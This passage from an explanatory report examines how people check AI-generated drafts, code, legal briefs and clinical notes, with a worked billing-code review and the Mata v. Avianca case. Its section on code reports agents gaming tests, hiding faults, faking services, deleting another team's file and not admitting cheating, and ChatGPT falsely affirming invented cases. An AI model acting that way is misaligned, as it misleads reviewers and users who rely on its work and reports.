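There is more direct evidence about citations. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called CORA, which answers medical questions and cites the documents it used. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. After each question, they saw CORA's answer, judged whether its citations supported it, and could change their own answer.

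In 48 cases, the physician's initial answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random, so the questions where they appeared may also have been harder. Still, the result suggests that although source links can make a draft quicker to check, a citation that appears to fit can also lead a reviewer to abandon a correct judgement.

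### Anchoring on the draft

Anchoring is the influence of a first figure or proposal on later judgement. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* gives the example of a teacher who sees the label "AI content: 87%" before reading an essay. The teacher may then read it with that number in mind, even knowing that such software makes mistakes.

A copilot's draft could have a similar effect, leading the reviewer to improve the details without asking whether the draft takes the right approach. A physician who starts with a reply about stomach viruses might make it warmer and clearer but never consider diabetes. This could explain why some physicians in the message experiment edited faulty drafts but left the errors in, though the results cannot confirm it.

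Most of the evidence for anchoring predates generative AI, and newer trials give only indirect support. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians used AI as either a first or a second opinion. Both led to better diagnoses than conventional resources alone, so any harm from seeing the AI's opinion first did not outweigh the benefit of having it.

Reaching a judgement before seeing the AI's answer does not fully protect a reviewer either. CORA's users committed to an answer first, yet they gave up a correct one in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong.

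### Rare errors

People find it hard to stay alert for something that rarely happens. Biro and colleagues suggest that this may have affected the physicians in their study, because most of the drafts were fine. They did not test this, which would have required giving some physicians a higher share of faulty drafts than others.

Most of the evidence that rarity matters comes from work other than reviewing generated drafts, such as the experiments with image annotators and recruiters.

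In one trial, however, pathologists were rarely misled by an AI model's errors. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists examined lung tissue with an AI model that classifies images. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. The paper reports only 12 readings in which a pathologist did worse by adopting a wrong prediction.

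The AI was wrong far more often in the mammogram experiment, yet the radiologists followed it much more readily than the pathologists did. How rare the AI's errors are therefore cannot be the only factor. The pathologists may have had clearer evidence, and in some of the other 108 readings they may have been wrong even without the AI.

### Missing content

To notice a wrong sentence, a reviewer has to read it and doubt it. To notice an omission, they have to work out independently what the draft should contain, for example by rereading the patient's message and listing the possible causes before looking at the drafted reply.

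Omissions are common in clinical drafts. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* cites a study of nearly 13,000 sentences from AI-generated notes, which found that the omission rate was 3.5% and the hallucination rate 1.5%. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians giving feedback on AI summaries of patients' records reported missing information more often than hallucinations.

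These figures show that omissions occur, but they include only the omissions that physicians found and reported. The message experiment doesn't help much either. Fifteen of the 20 physicians missed the diabetes case, but at least 13 also missed the typo and the outdated vaccine advice, and a difference of two people could easily be chance.

The claim that people are especially bad at finding omissions still rests mostly on older research, in which users overlooked problems that an automated system had not flagged. AI reviewers seem to have the same weakness. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, and the seven that no AI system caught were all omissions.

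### Expertise and disclosure

Expertise makes reviewers more critical in some experiments, as it did with the radiologists. In the study by Hazra and colleagues, participants with a PhD changed AI-written abstracts more than the others did. These findings don't show whether such expertise lasts when people stop doing the work by hand.

Telling reviewers that a draft comes from an AI may do little to make them more careful. When the editors knew the source of each abstract, they made about the same number of changes to AI-written and human-written ones. This was mainly because they changed the human-written abstracts less than when they didn't know the source. Disclosure had only a minor effect on how they edited the AI-written ones.

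Giving reviewers a more specific prompt seems to work better. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-generated plans for writing tasks. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance without making the work feel harder.

### When reviewers reject good output

The message experiment counted only the errors that physicians left in, so it could not detect the opposite fault, under-reliance, which means rejecting or ignoring output that is good enough to use. A physician who discarded all 18 drafts and wrote every reply from scratch might have had a perfect score. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that older research calls under-reliance "disuse" and that false alarms often cause it.

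The CORA experiment measured how often physicians wrongly rejected CORA's answers and how often they wrongly accepted them. In 171 cases, the physician's first answer was wrong and CORA's was right. The physicians switched to the right answer in 110 of these cases and rejected it in 61. They gave up a correct answer for CORA's wrong one only 17 times, so they lost more correct answers by trusting CORA too little than by trusting it too much.

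This happened because CORA was usually right, so the physicians had more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. They made the wrong choice about 36% of the time when CORA was right and 35% of the time when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They adopted correct advice in 77% of cases when they thought a citation supported it and in 34% when they thought none did.

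*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an early trial, is often cited as an example of under-reliance. It gave some of its 50 physicians access to GPT-4 and found no significant improvement in their diagnoses. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who had only conventional resources. The physicians with GPT-4 may have rejected good answers or written worse prompts than the researchers did, and the scores alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

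People can also undervalue a tool they have just seen do well. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams and getting one, three or five wrong. Participants could then bid to use the tool on another diagram, for a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents respectively.

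If participants had expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate, the chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. They bid well below that for the most accurate tool, and their bids fell by only 6 cents while the value fell by 20. Some of this caution may have been reasonable, since participants had to write the prompts themselves and might have doubted their ability. Mistakes on simple diagrams did not put them off significantly more than mistakes on complex ones, although someone who saw a colleague fail at an easy task would probably worry about the colleague's other work.

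## Checking generated code

In early studies of copilots that offered only short completions, Barke et al. and Mozannar et al. found that developers often glanced at a suggestion, accepted it provisionally and put off checking it properly. The risk was limited when the suggestion was one line in a file they were already working on. An agent's pull request may change several files and come with its own tests and summary, and a developer who puts off checking it may merge all of it unread.

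### Common faults

The faults in generated code that cause the most trouble look like solutions. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, analysed 1,154 online posts in which developers discussed low-quality AI output. Some posts describe agents that hid a problem instead of fixing it, by adding a delay, silencing a warning about mismatched data types or deleting the method that failed. One agent invented external services and wrote fake versions of them, so the connection appeared to work. Another made a security routine finish early, which skipped most of the checks on what users were allowed to do.

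Generated code can also be much longer than it needs to be. In one post, a designer had built a web application with AI, and the freelancer who came in to repair it deleted more than 90 of its 100 files. Needless code gives the reviewer more to read and later developers more to maintain. These stories date from 2025 and come from people who were discussing bad AI output online, so they can't be used to estimate how common such problems are.

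In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Of the defects that people pointed out in agents' code, 54% were functional, compared with 43% in human-written code. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) defines a functional defect as a feature that is missing or works incorrectly. Logical errors made up 9% of the defects in agents' code and 16% in human-written code. The comments only record defects that reviewers noticed, and plausible but wrong logic is easy to miss, so the lower share doesn't prove that agents are better at logic.

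Security flaws are also easy to overlook. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment by Perry and colleagues in which 47 people did security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure.

### How often agents cheat

An agent can also engage in reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. In a pull request, the agent might weaken a test until faulty code passes, or change the expected result to match whatever the code returns.

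Some models cheat far more often than others. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports tracker rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Small differences may be due to chance. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its uncertainty range runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

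These figures cover more than altered tests. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of program files deleted a file another team was still using. A low cheating rate also doesn't guarantee good code. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, but Kan and colleagues called it bad at software engineering.

Agents may cheat more when they know that passing the tests is enough. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with six leading models in which agents were told that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. A third of them cheated in the first round, before they could see any other agent's work. Most agents that later saw a teammate's cheat copied it, even when it was labeled "rejected". A developer who finds an altered test therefore has good reason to start a new session in which the agent can't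 see the old attempt.

Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. User reports are also not a reliable measure of how common altered tests are. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 45 reports of test tampering among 3,607 incidents, but nobody has verified them, and users can't report changes they don't notice.

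### Checking one change in six steps

Suppose a company charges its subscribers every 30 days, and they complain that the payment date keeps moving. A developer asks an agent to switch to monthly billing. The agent changes 40 lines, 18 in the billing code and 22 in three new tests. All the tests pass, and the agent summarizes the change as "monthly billing, with short months handled".

The developer can check this change in six steps. The early steps are usually quick, and if the change fails one of them, the developer can avoid spending time on the later ones.

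| Step | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm that it solves the right problem | A misread request, or work that somebody has already done | Faults in the code |
| 2. Compare the plan or summary with the actual changes | Edits nobody asked for, and promised work that is absent | A mistake that is in both |
| 3. Run it | Crashes, fake connections and visibly wrong results | Any situation the developer doesn't try |
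| 4. Examine the tests | Weakened tests, and situations with no test | A wrong expectation that the developer shares |
| 5. Read the risky parts closely | Wrong logic and missing security checks | Effects on code the developer doesn't open |
| 6. Look at design and maintainability | Needless code, and code that doesn't suit the project | Problems that build up over many changes |

Before reading any code, the developer writes down the intent: each customer should pay on the day of the month they joined, or on the last day if the month is too short. Monthly billing is the right approach, so the review continues. A review can sometimes stop at this point because the pull request duplicates other work, which a developer can often spot without studying the code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Ehsani and colleagues in which duplicate work was one of the main reasons for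 rejecting agents' pull requests.

Next, the developer compares the summary with the diff, a view of the lines that the agent added and removed. If the agent wrote a plan first, the developer can reject a bad approach before there is any code to read. In this case the agent changed only the billing file and the test file, as expected. A mismatch would have been a warning sign. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Gong and colleagues, who found that projects were less likely to accept pull requests whose descriptions didn't match the code. Here the phrase "short months handled" seems to match the code, but that doesn't show whether the code handles short months correctly.

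The developer then runs the change with a test customer who joined on 15 March. When the developer moves the clock forward, the payments fall on 15 April, 15 May and 15 June. A run against the real payment service would also have revealed a fake connection like the one in the online posts. But the test with this customer shows only that the code works for a customer who joined in the middle of a month.

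The fourth step is to examine the tests, beginning with any that the agent changed or deleted. Here it only added new ones. The developer reads what each test expects:

- A customer who joined on 15 March pays on 15 April.
- A customer who joined on 10 December pays on 10 January.
- A customer who joined on 31 January pays on 28 February.

All three dates are right, but each test covers only one payment, and none covers the payment that follows a short month. The developer can also break the code on purpose and check that at least one test fails, which shows whether the tests can catch an error.

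The gap in the tests sends the developer to the line that calculates the next payment date. It takes the date of the last payment and adds a month. The developer works through the dates by hand for the customer who joined on 31 January:

| Payment | Intended date | Date the code gives |
|---|---|---|
| First | 28 February | 28 February |
| Second | 31 March | 28 March |
| Third | 30 April | 28 April |
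| Fourth | 31 May | 28 May |

After February, the code has no record that this customer joined on the 31st, so it charges them early in every longer month. The fix is to calculate each date from the day the customer joined and add a test that covers several payments. Running the program over two months for this customer would also have exposed the fault, but the developer had no particular reason to try that until the tests showed the gap.

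These steps are supported mainly by what reviewers say they do. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. For AI-written ones, respondents gave higher priority to running the code, inspecting the tests and checking the context, and relied less on test coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. For AI-written code, 55.2% considered reasoning through critical cases themselves to be enough evidence for approval, compared with 28.5% for human-written code. Such reasoning exposed the billing fault, but the survey didn't measure how many faults it finds in practice.

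Close reading probably works less well as the code gets harder. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision. The developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, but labeling the author as human or AI had no clear effect. Some of Rahman and colleagues' respondents write part of the code again themselves when the logic is difficult. This takes longer but gives them an independent result to compare with the agent's.

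The last step is to ask whether the change belongs in the project in this form. The company may already have a function that calculates monthly dates, in which case the agent has created a second one that someone will have to maintain. For reasons like this, maintainers reject some changes that pass every test. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) cites a study of open-source projects that adopted an AI agent for coding. Development sped up at first, but the code became more complex and triggered more warnings from automatic checks, and the projects with these problems later slowed down.

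### Matching effort to risk

The six steps set the order of the checks but not how closely to read each part of a large change. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) addresses this gap. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, developed the framework with researchers at Lund University and 17 practitioners, then surveyed another 43 software professionals.

JetBrains points out that a language model presents every line with the same apparent confidence, whether the task was easy or hard for it. A cautious reviewer would therefore have to read everything, which takes too long when an agent changes thousands of lines. In *The Fast and Spurious* (Afroz, Feng and colleagues, 2026), frequent AI users reported having more code to review. JetBrains proposes what it calls trust calibration, in which review tools mark how risky each segment of a change is and how much confidence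 it deserves, so that developers can focus where they are most needed.

The proposal fits Lijo's calculation, in which the best checking time depends on how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. Both can vary within one pull request, so in the billing change, the line that sets the payment date deserves more time than the name of a test. The developer knows this from what the line does, without any signal from the model.

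Risk marks help mainly with the fifth step. They can't easily flag a missing test or security check, because there is no line to mark. Wrong marks could also do harm, since a developer may skip a faulty segment that the tool has marked as safe. JetBrains' evidence is about what practitioners want from such a tool, so it doesn't show that they would find more defects with one.

### What reviewers do in practice

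Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 61.1% said they required more evidence for it. If they still had doubts at the end of a review, 43.9% would block an AI-written pull request, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

Public records don't clearly show this extra care. Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents submitted to popular projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They found no recorded review for 61% of them, and another 23% had reviews only from AI agents. People visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

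The low rate of human review seems to have more to do with the projects than with AI authorship. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, human reviewers took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones. Some developers also read a change and merge it without commenting, and Duma and colleagues had to count these changes as unreviewed.

In these shared projects, 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with 2% on human-written pull requests. Telling an agent to fix something can be part of a careful review, but it doesn't show that anyone has judged the whole change. Some of the other comments don't show this either, because Duma and colleagues count brief approvals such as "lgtm" (looks good to me) as human review.

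Review habits may also have changed since the early agents. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that over half of the agents' pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen close to the usual 14% or so for human-written ones. But for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, only the developer who had started the agent examined the work, compared with 21.5% for human-written code. That developer knows best what the code is meant to do, but may also misunderstand it in the same way as the agent.

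Agarwal and colleagues warn that the results can reverse if researchers make different but equally reasonable choices, such as whether to count that developer as an independent reviewer. They also cite a conflicting study by Yu and colleagues, in which individual reviewers approved more of the agents' work over time and commented on it less.

Zhong and colleagues found that reviewers were trying to understand the code in 17% of their opening comments on agents' code, compared with 31% for human-written code. Conversations about agents' code were 11.8% longer, partly because agents replied. In one conversation, an agent offered to create a separate pull request, but the reviewer later learned that it couldn't.

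Zhong and colleagues also report that 47.6% of conversations about human-written code led to a related change without any reply from an agent, compared with 17.5% for agents' code. This gap is smaller than it looks, because two thirds of the conversations about agents' code continued with an agent's reply. Among the rest, roughly half led to a change, about the same share as for human-written code.

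Programming experience affects how often people check generated code more than it affects their opinion of the code. Fawzy and colleagues surveyed 162 people who did "vibe coding", generating software with prompts and judging it mainly by running it. Professional developers, novices and people with no programming background described the code's faults similarly. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked the code before using it, and the only people who said they never did had no programming background.

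People who spent more time coding without AI also checked more often. After Fawzy and colleagues controlled for this and other habits, being a professional no longer predicted how often someone checked. The survey can't show that practice causes people to check, but those without a programming background were more likely to give up on a fault because they couldn't understand the code. Such a user could still run the billing program, but would find the fault only by testing a customer who joined at the end of a month and checking payments after the first.

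## Checking documents in law, medicine and business

To check a legal brief, a clinical note or a business report, a reviewer has to compare it with something outside it, such as a court's decision, a recording, a contract or a set of accounts. The reviewer can't run the document to find errors, the way a developer can run a billing program and see it charge a customer on the wrong day.

### Checking claim by claim

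To check a draft thoroughly, the reviewer first splits it into separate claims. They find a source for each claim and read enough of the source to confirm that it supports the claim. They then list what the document should contain, given its purpose, and look for anything missing.

Suppose that in spring 2026 a company has to decide whether to keep one of its shops. A manager gives a copilot the lease, and it returns this summary:

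> The lease runs for ten years from 1 April 2022 at a rent of £48,000 a year. The tenant may end it after five years by giving six months' notice. The landlord is responsible for repairs to the building.

These three sentences contain five claims. Checking each claim is safer than checking each sentence, because the second sentence gives the right notice period but the wrong date.

| Claim in the summary | Terms of the lease | Result |
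|---|---|---|
| The lease runs for ten years from 1 April 2022 | Ten years from 1 April 2022 | Supported |
| The rent is £48,000 a year | £48,000 a year | Supported |
| The tenant may end the lease after five years | The tenant may end it on 1 April 2027 and on no other date | Wrong |
| The tenant must give six months' notice | At least six months' notice, in writing | Supported, but incomplete |
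| The landlord is responsible for repairs to the building | The landlord repairs the roof and outside walls, and the tenant repairs everything else | Too broad |

The summary is wrong about when the company can end the lease. "After five years" suggests that the company can leave at any time from April 2027, but it has only one chance to leave and must give notice by 1 October 2026. If it misses that date, it owes another five years' rent, which is £240,000 at the current rate. A manager who only glanced at the clause might have thought it confirmed the summary, because the clause does let the company leave at the five-year point.

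To look for omissions, the manager puts the summary aside and lists what anyone would need to know before deciding whether to keep a shop: the length of the lease, the rent, when the rent can change, how to leave, who pays for repairs, and any other charges. The summary doesn't mention rent changes or other charges. The manager checks the lease and finds no other charges, but one clause raises the rent to the market rate on 1 April 2027. That increase could settle the decision, and checking the summary's five claims would not have revealed it.

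Tests of AI judges, which are language models prompted to assess another model's output, provide some evidence that such a list helps. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found that judges rarely noticed omissions when asked an open question about what was missing, but noticed more when they first listed the facts and then checked each one. This is only indirect evidence about human reviewers.

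Some claims have no source. If a report states that sales fell 8% because of bad weather, a reviewer can confirm the 8% from the accounts but not the reason. They then have to find other evidence, mark the claim as an opinion or take it out. In a long report, tracing every claim could take longer than writing the report, so reviewers check the riskiest claims first, as in code review.

### *Mata v. Avianca*

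The best-known failure to check a source occurred in a New York lawsuit. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury. In January 2023, Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. Steven Schwartz, one of Mata's lawyers, used ChatGPT to research the reply. ChatGPT invented court decisions that supported Mata, and Schwartz cited them.

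In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) later described how the lawyers had missed or ignored the warning signs. Schwartz could not practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the document. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar but didn't look up any of the cases. Schwartz looked for the full text of one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it. He assumed it might be unpublished or hard to access, and told the court, "I just never thought it could be made up."

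Avianca's lawyers wrote in March that they couldn't find most of the cases, and that the few they had found did not support Mata's argument. The court also searched, then ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. ChatGPT responded to Mata's lawyers that the cases "indeed exist" and were in the databases LexisNexis and Westlaw, according to *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, an encyclopedia article. Mata's lawyers gave the court excerpts from the supposed decisions, which were also fake.

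ChatGPT's assurance was worthless as a check because it came from the same system as the citations. An independent source, the clerk of the court that had supposedly decided *Varghese*, confirmed that the decision was not genuine, and its case number belonged to a different case. The text was also suspicious, since it began with a claim about a man's death and then described a passenger who was refused a seat on an overbooked flight.

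Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they stood by the cases after others had questioned them, and he imposed a $5,000 penalty.

### How common false citations are

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings with AI-invented content. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The total was 712 eleven months earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

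The problem may now be easing. The database has 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, and told Robert that there were not that many cases, all things considered. But the recent figures may rise as courts publish more decisions and Charlotin finds older ones.

The database can't show how often lawyers file false citations. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, notes that the database includes only cases in which a court addressed the problem, and that nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged. By Vaquill's count in October, 885 of the 1,492 US cases involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Not all of the cases ended in a penalty.

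Specialist legal tools also make mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Magesh and colleagues, who found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in AI research tools that retrieve real legal documents before answering. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from Westlaw. The court warned that even tools from trusted legal technology companies still carry a risk of errors.

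Lawyers can also pick up AI-generated text without opening a chatbot. In November 2026, the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor in England had cited an imaginary case, apparently from an AI answer that came up in an internet search. Two High Court judges found the prosecutor's explanation unsatisfactory, according to the report, which *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes.

### Real cases cited for the wrong point

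An invented citation is quick to check because the only question is whether the case exists. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool that matches a citation to its case in CourtListener, a public collection of court records. A related tool for developers checks every citation in a brief against more than 18 million citations. If a search finds nothing, the lawyer should leave the case out until they have found and read the decision.

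A real case passes this test even if it has nothing to do with the argument, so the lawyer still has to open the decision, find the relevant passage, and work out whether it is the court's own ruling or its summary of one side's argument. The lawyer also has to check that the facts are similar enough for the ruling to apply and that no later court has overturned the decision. This last check usually means paying for a citator, a service that tracks how courts have treated earlier cases. In Lijo's terms, k might be a minute for an invented case and half an hour for a misused one.

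One citation in *Mata* shows how a quick search can mislead. ChatGPT cited a 2008 appeals court decision called *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, which does not exist. The US Supreme Court decided a case of that name in 1996, but it was about compensation for a relative's death and didn't discuss how a bankruptcy affects the deadline for suing, the point Mata's lawyers needed. Someone who searched only for the name would have found the real case and might have stopped there.

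Errors like this seem to be making up more of the problem. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. That month the same court fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* and wrote that a more forthcoming lawyer would probably have received a lighter penalty. Charlotin's database also distinguishes between the two kinds of error, and lists one British case from November 2025 as having one fabricated decision and four misrepresented ones.

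In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a 2026 case in Delaware's Court of Chancery, a lawyer corrected only the visible part of such an error. In January, the defendants pointed out that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day to revising the brief with generative AI without verifying its citations.

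The lawyer then filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but still described the cases inaccurately. This made the false descriptions harder to catch, because a reader could no longer search the decisions for the exact words. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) adds that the lawyer blamed a paralegal's review and still insisted that the cases were real and supported the argument.

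A brief can also cite every case correctly and still harm the client. Hicks describes a test by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. A lawyer could catch a dropped argument by checking the new draft against a list of the arguments in the earlier filings. Whether a concession is wise depends on the client's aims, so a lawyer can't settle that question by checking court records.

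### Clinical notes from recorded consultations

An AI scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts a clinical note, which the clinician reviews before it enters the patient's record. Checking the note means comparing it with the conversation, but some products delete the recording and transcript, according to *For the record*, a review of 57 studies by O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026). Clinicians may then have only their memory to check against. Even if the recording is available, playing it back takes as long as the consultation did.

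The most detailed recent count of mistakes in such notes is *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. An AI model proposed thousands of possible errors, and two models then tried to refute the more important ones, with a third deciding when they disagreed. At least one error survived in 177 notes, or 31.3%. They included the following:

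- A clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave half that dose.
- A patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, and the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. That could lead someone to withhold aspirin during a suspected heart attack.
- A clinician mentioned a thumb splint, then immediately changed it to a wrist brace. The note recorded that the splint had been applied.
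- A consultation took place by telephone, but the note described a physical examination.

Someone who knows what happened in the consultation can easily recognise all four, but a colleague who reads the note a month later will find them much harder to catch, because an aspirin allergy doesn't look odd on the page. The clinician who was there therefore has the best chance of catching them, especially while the conversation is fresh.

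None of the consultations were live. Most were recordings, either made with actors playing patients or taken from an existing research collection, and the researchers wrote 40 themselves. The scribes also had no access to patient records, and having it might have kept them from inventing names and dates. Without those errors, the share of faulty notes falls to 24.8%. The researchers work for Composo, which evaluates AI systems and so benefits if customers worry about errors, but they published their findings and methods in full.

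Two clinicians checked samples of the errors and agreed that nearly all were genuine, 20 of 21 in one case and 12 of 12 in the other. They also judged that 13 candidates the AI models had rejected were genuine errors. The models may have been too strict, although Fox and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may tend to agree with whatever someone flags.

The share of notes found to contain errors depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. In a sample of 115 notes, AI reviewers found errors in 27.8% when they had to reject any candidate error they could reasonably dispute. One of the models, working alone under that rule, found errors in 54.8%. When the other model was asked instead what a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, the figure rose to 96.5%. That question is the closest to the one a clinician faces before signing, so "one note in three"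 probably understates how many notes need some editing.

### Omissions and editing time

*One note in three* cites three other studies that found omissions to be the most common errors in AI-drafted notes. Biro and colleagues, who also ran the patient message experiment, found that omissions made up 83% of errors for one scribe and 54% for another. Anderson and colleagues found 76% across five products, and Kernberg and colleagues found 86% in notes written by ChatGPT-4.

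In the Composo researchers' own count, only 23% of errors were omissions. They suggest that different reviewing standards could explain the gap, since it's easier to prove that a dose is wrong than that a missing fact should have been included. But the share rose only to 28% with their lenient reviewer, so strictness alone doesn't explain the gap. Differences in the products and in how possible errors were found may also contribute.

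People also often omit information when they write notes. O'Kane and colleagues report that, in a direct comparison, AI omitted less than clinicians did but added more irrelevant or invented content. Invented content may be more dangerous than omissions. In one study they cite, 44% of the sentences with hallucinations could have caused major harm if left uncorrected, compared with 16.7% of the omissions.

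Few studies measure how long it takes to edit these notes. O'Kane and colleagues cite simulations in which clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes on each draft. At that rate, a clinician who saw 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing. This could still be quicker than writing the notes from scratch, but the figure doesn't measure how many mistakes remained after editing.

Results from clinics are mixed. Most studies that compared the same clinicians before and after they got an AI scribe found that they spent less time on notes, but few of these studies had a control group. In a trial of two scribes, the time savings were modest and only one product did better than usual care. Several studies also found that notes got longer, which gives the clinician more to check and the next reader more to read.

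### Drafted replies to patients

Two large studies of AI-drafted replies to patients seem to disagree about whether the drafts help, but they measured different things. Dartmouth's press release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, warned that doctors might spend longer editing drafts than writing replies themselves. Researchers at New York University (NYU) found that using a draft made replies about 7% faster.

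For *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth collected 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinicians. They used most of these to train models, then tested the models' draft replies on sets of 100 to 300 messages. An AI judge compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written without seeing the draft. No clinician edited the drafts, and nobody measured time.

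The comparison produced two figures. Precision (P) is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall (R) is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. The researchers combined them into a single score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a draft has ten sentences, the clinician's reply has five, and two of them match. Precision is 20%, recall is 40% and the score is about 27%. To turn the draft into the reply, the clinician would have to delete eight sentences and write three.

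The best commercial model in the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra guidance on what good replies contain, scored 26%. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret this as a 26% reduction in editing, assuming that deleting and adding text take equal effort. When they used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it scored 24%, slightly less than the model. Competent clinicians often answer the same message differently, so much of the mismatch reflects preference rather than mistakes.

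Some of the differences matter, however. Without special guidance or training, the smaller models included questions about symptoms in 2% of their drafts, while clinicians included them in 36% of their replies. The models also offered a medical assessment far more often than the clinicians did. In one example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The model drafted a reply about changes to her diet that the medicine might require, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

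The NYU study covered more than 55,000 messages in a live system between October 2023 and August 2024. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that clinicians started from a draft about a fifth of the time and saved around 20 seconds when they did. They could ignore any draft that looked unhelpful, so the drafts they used were probably better than average, whereas the Dartmouth scores include all the drafts.

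The 20-second saving also excludes the time clinicians spent on drafts they didn't use. If clinicians use 20 out of 100 drafts and save 20 seconds on each, they save 400 seconds. Spending just five seconds on each of the other 80 drafts would cancel that saving. The NYU researchers couldn't tell how often clinicians read the unused drafts, but they estimated that reading both a draft and the patient's message took more than twice as long as reading the message alone.

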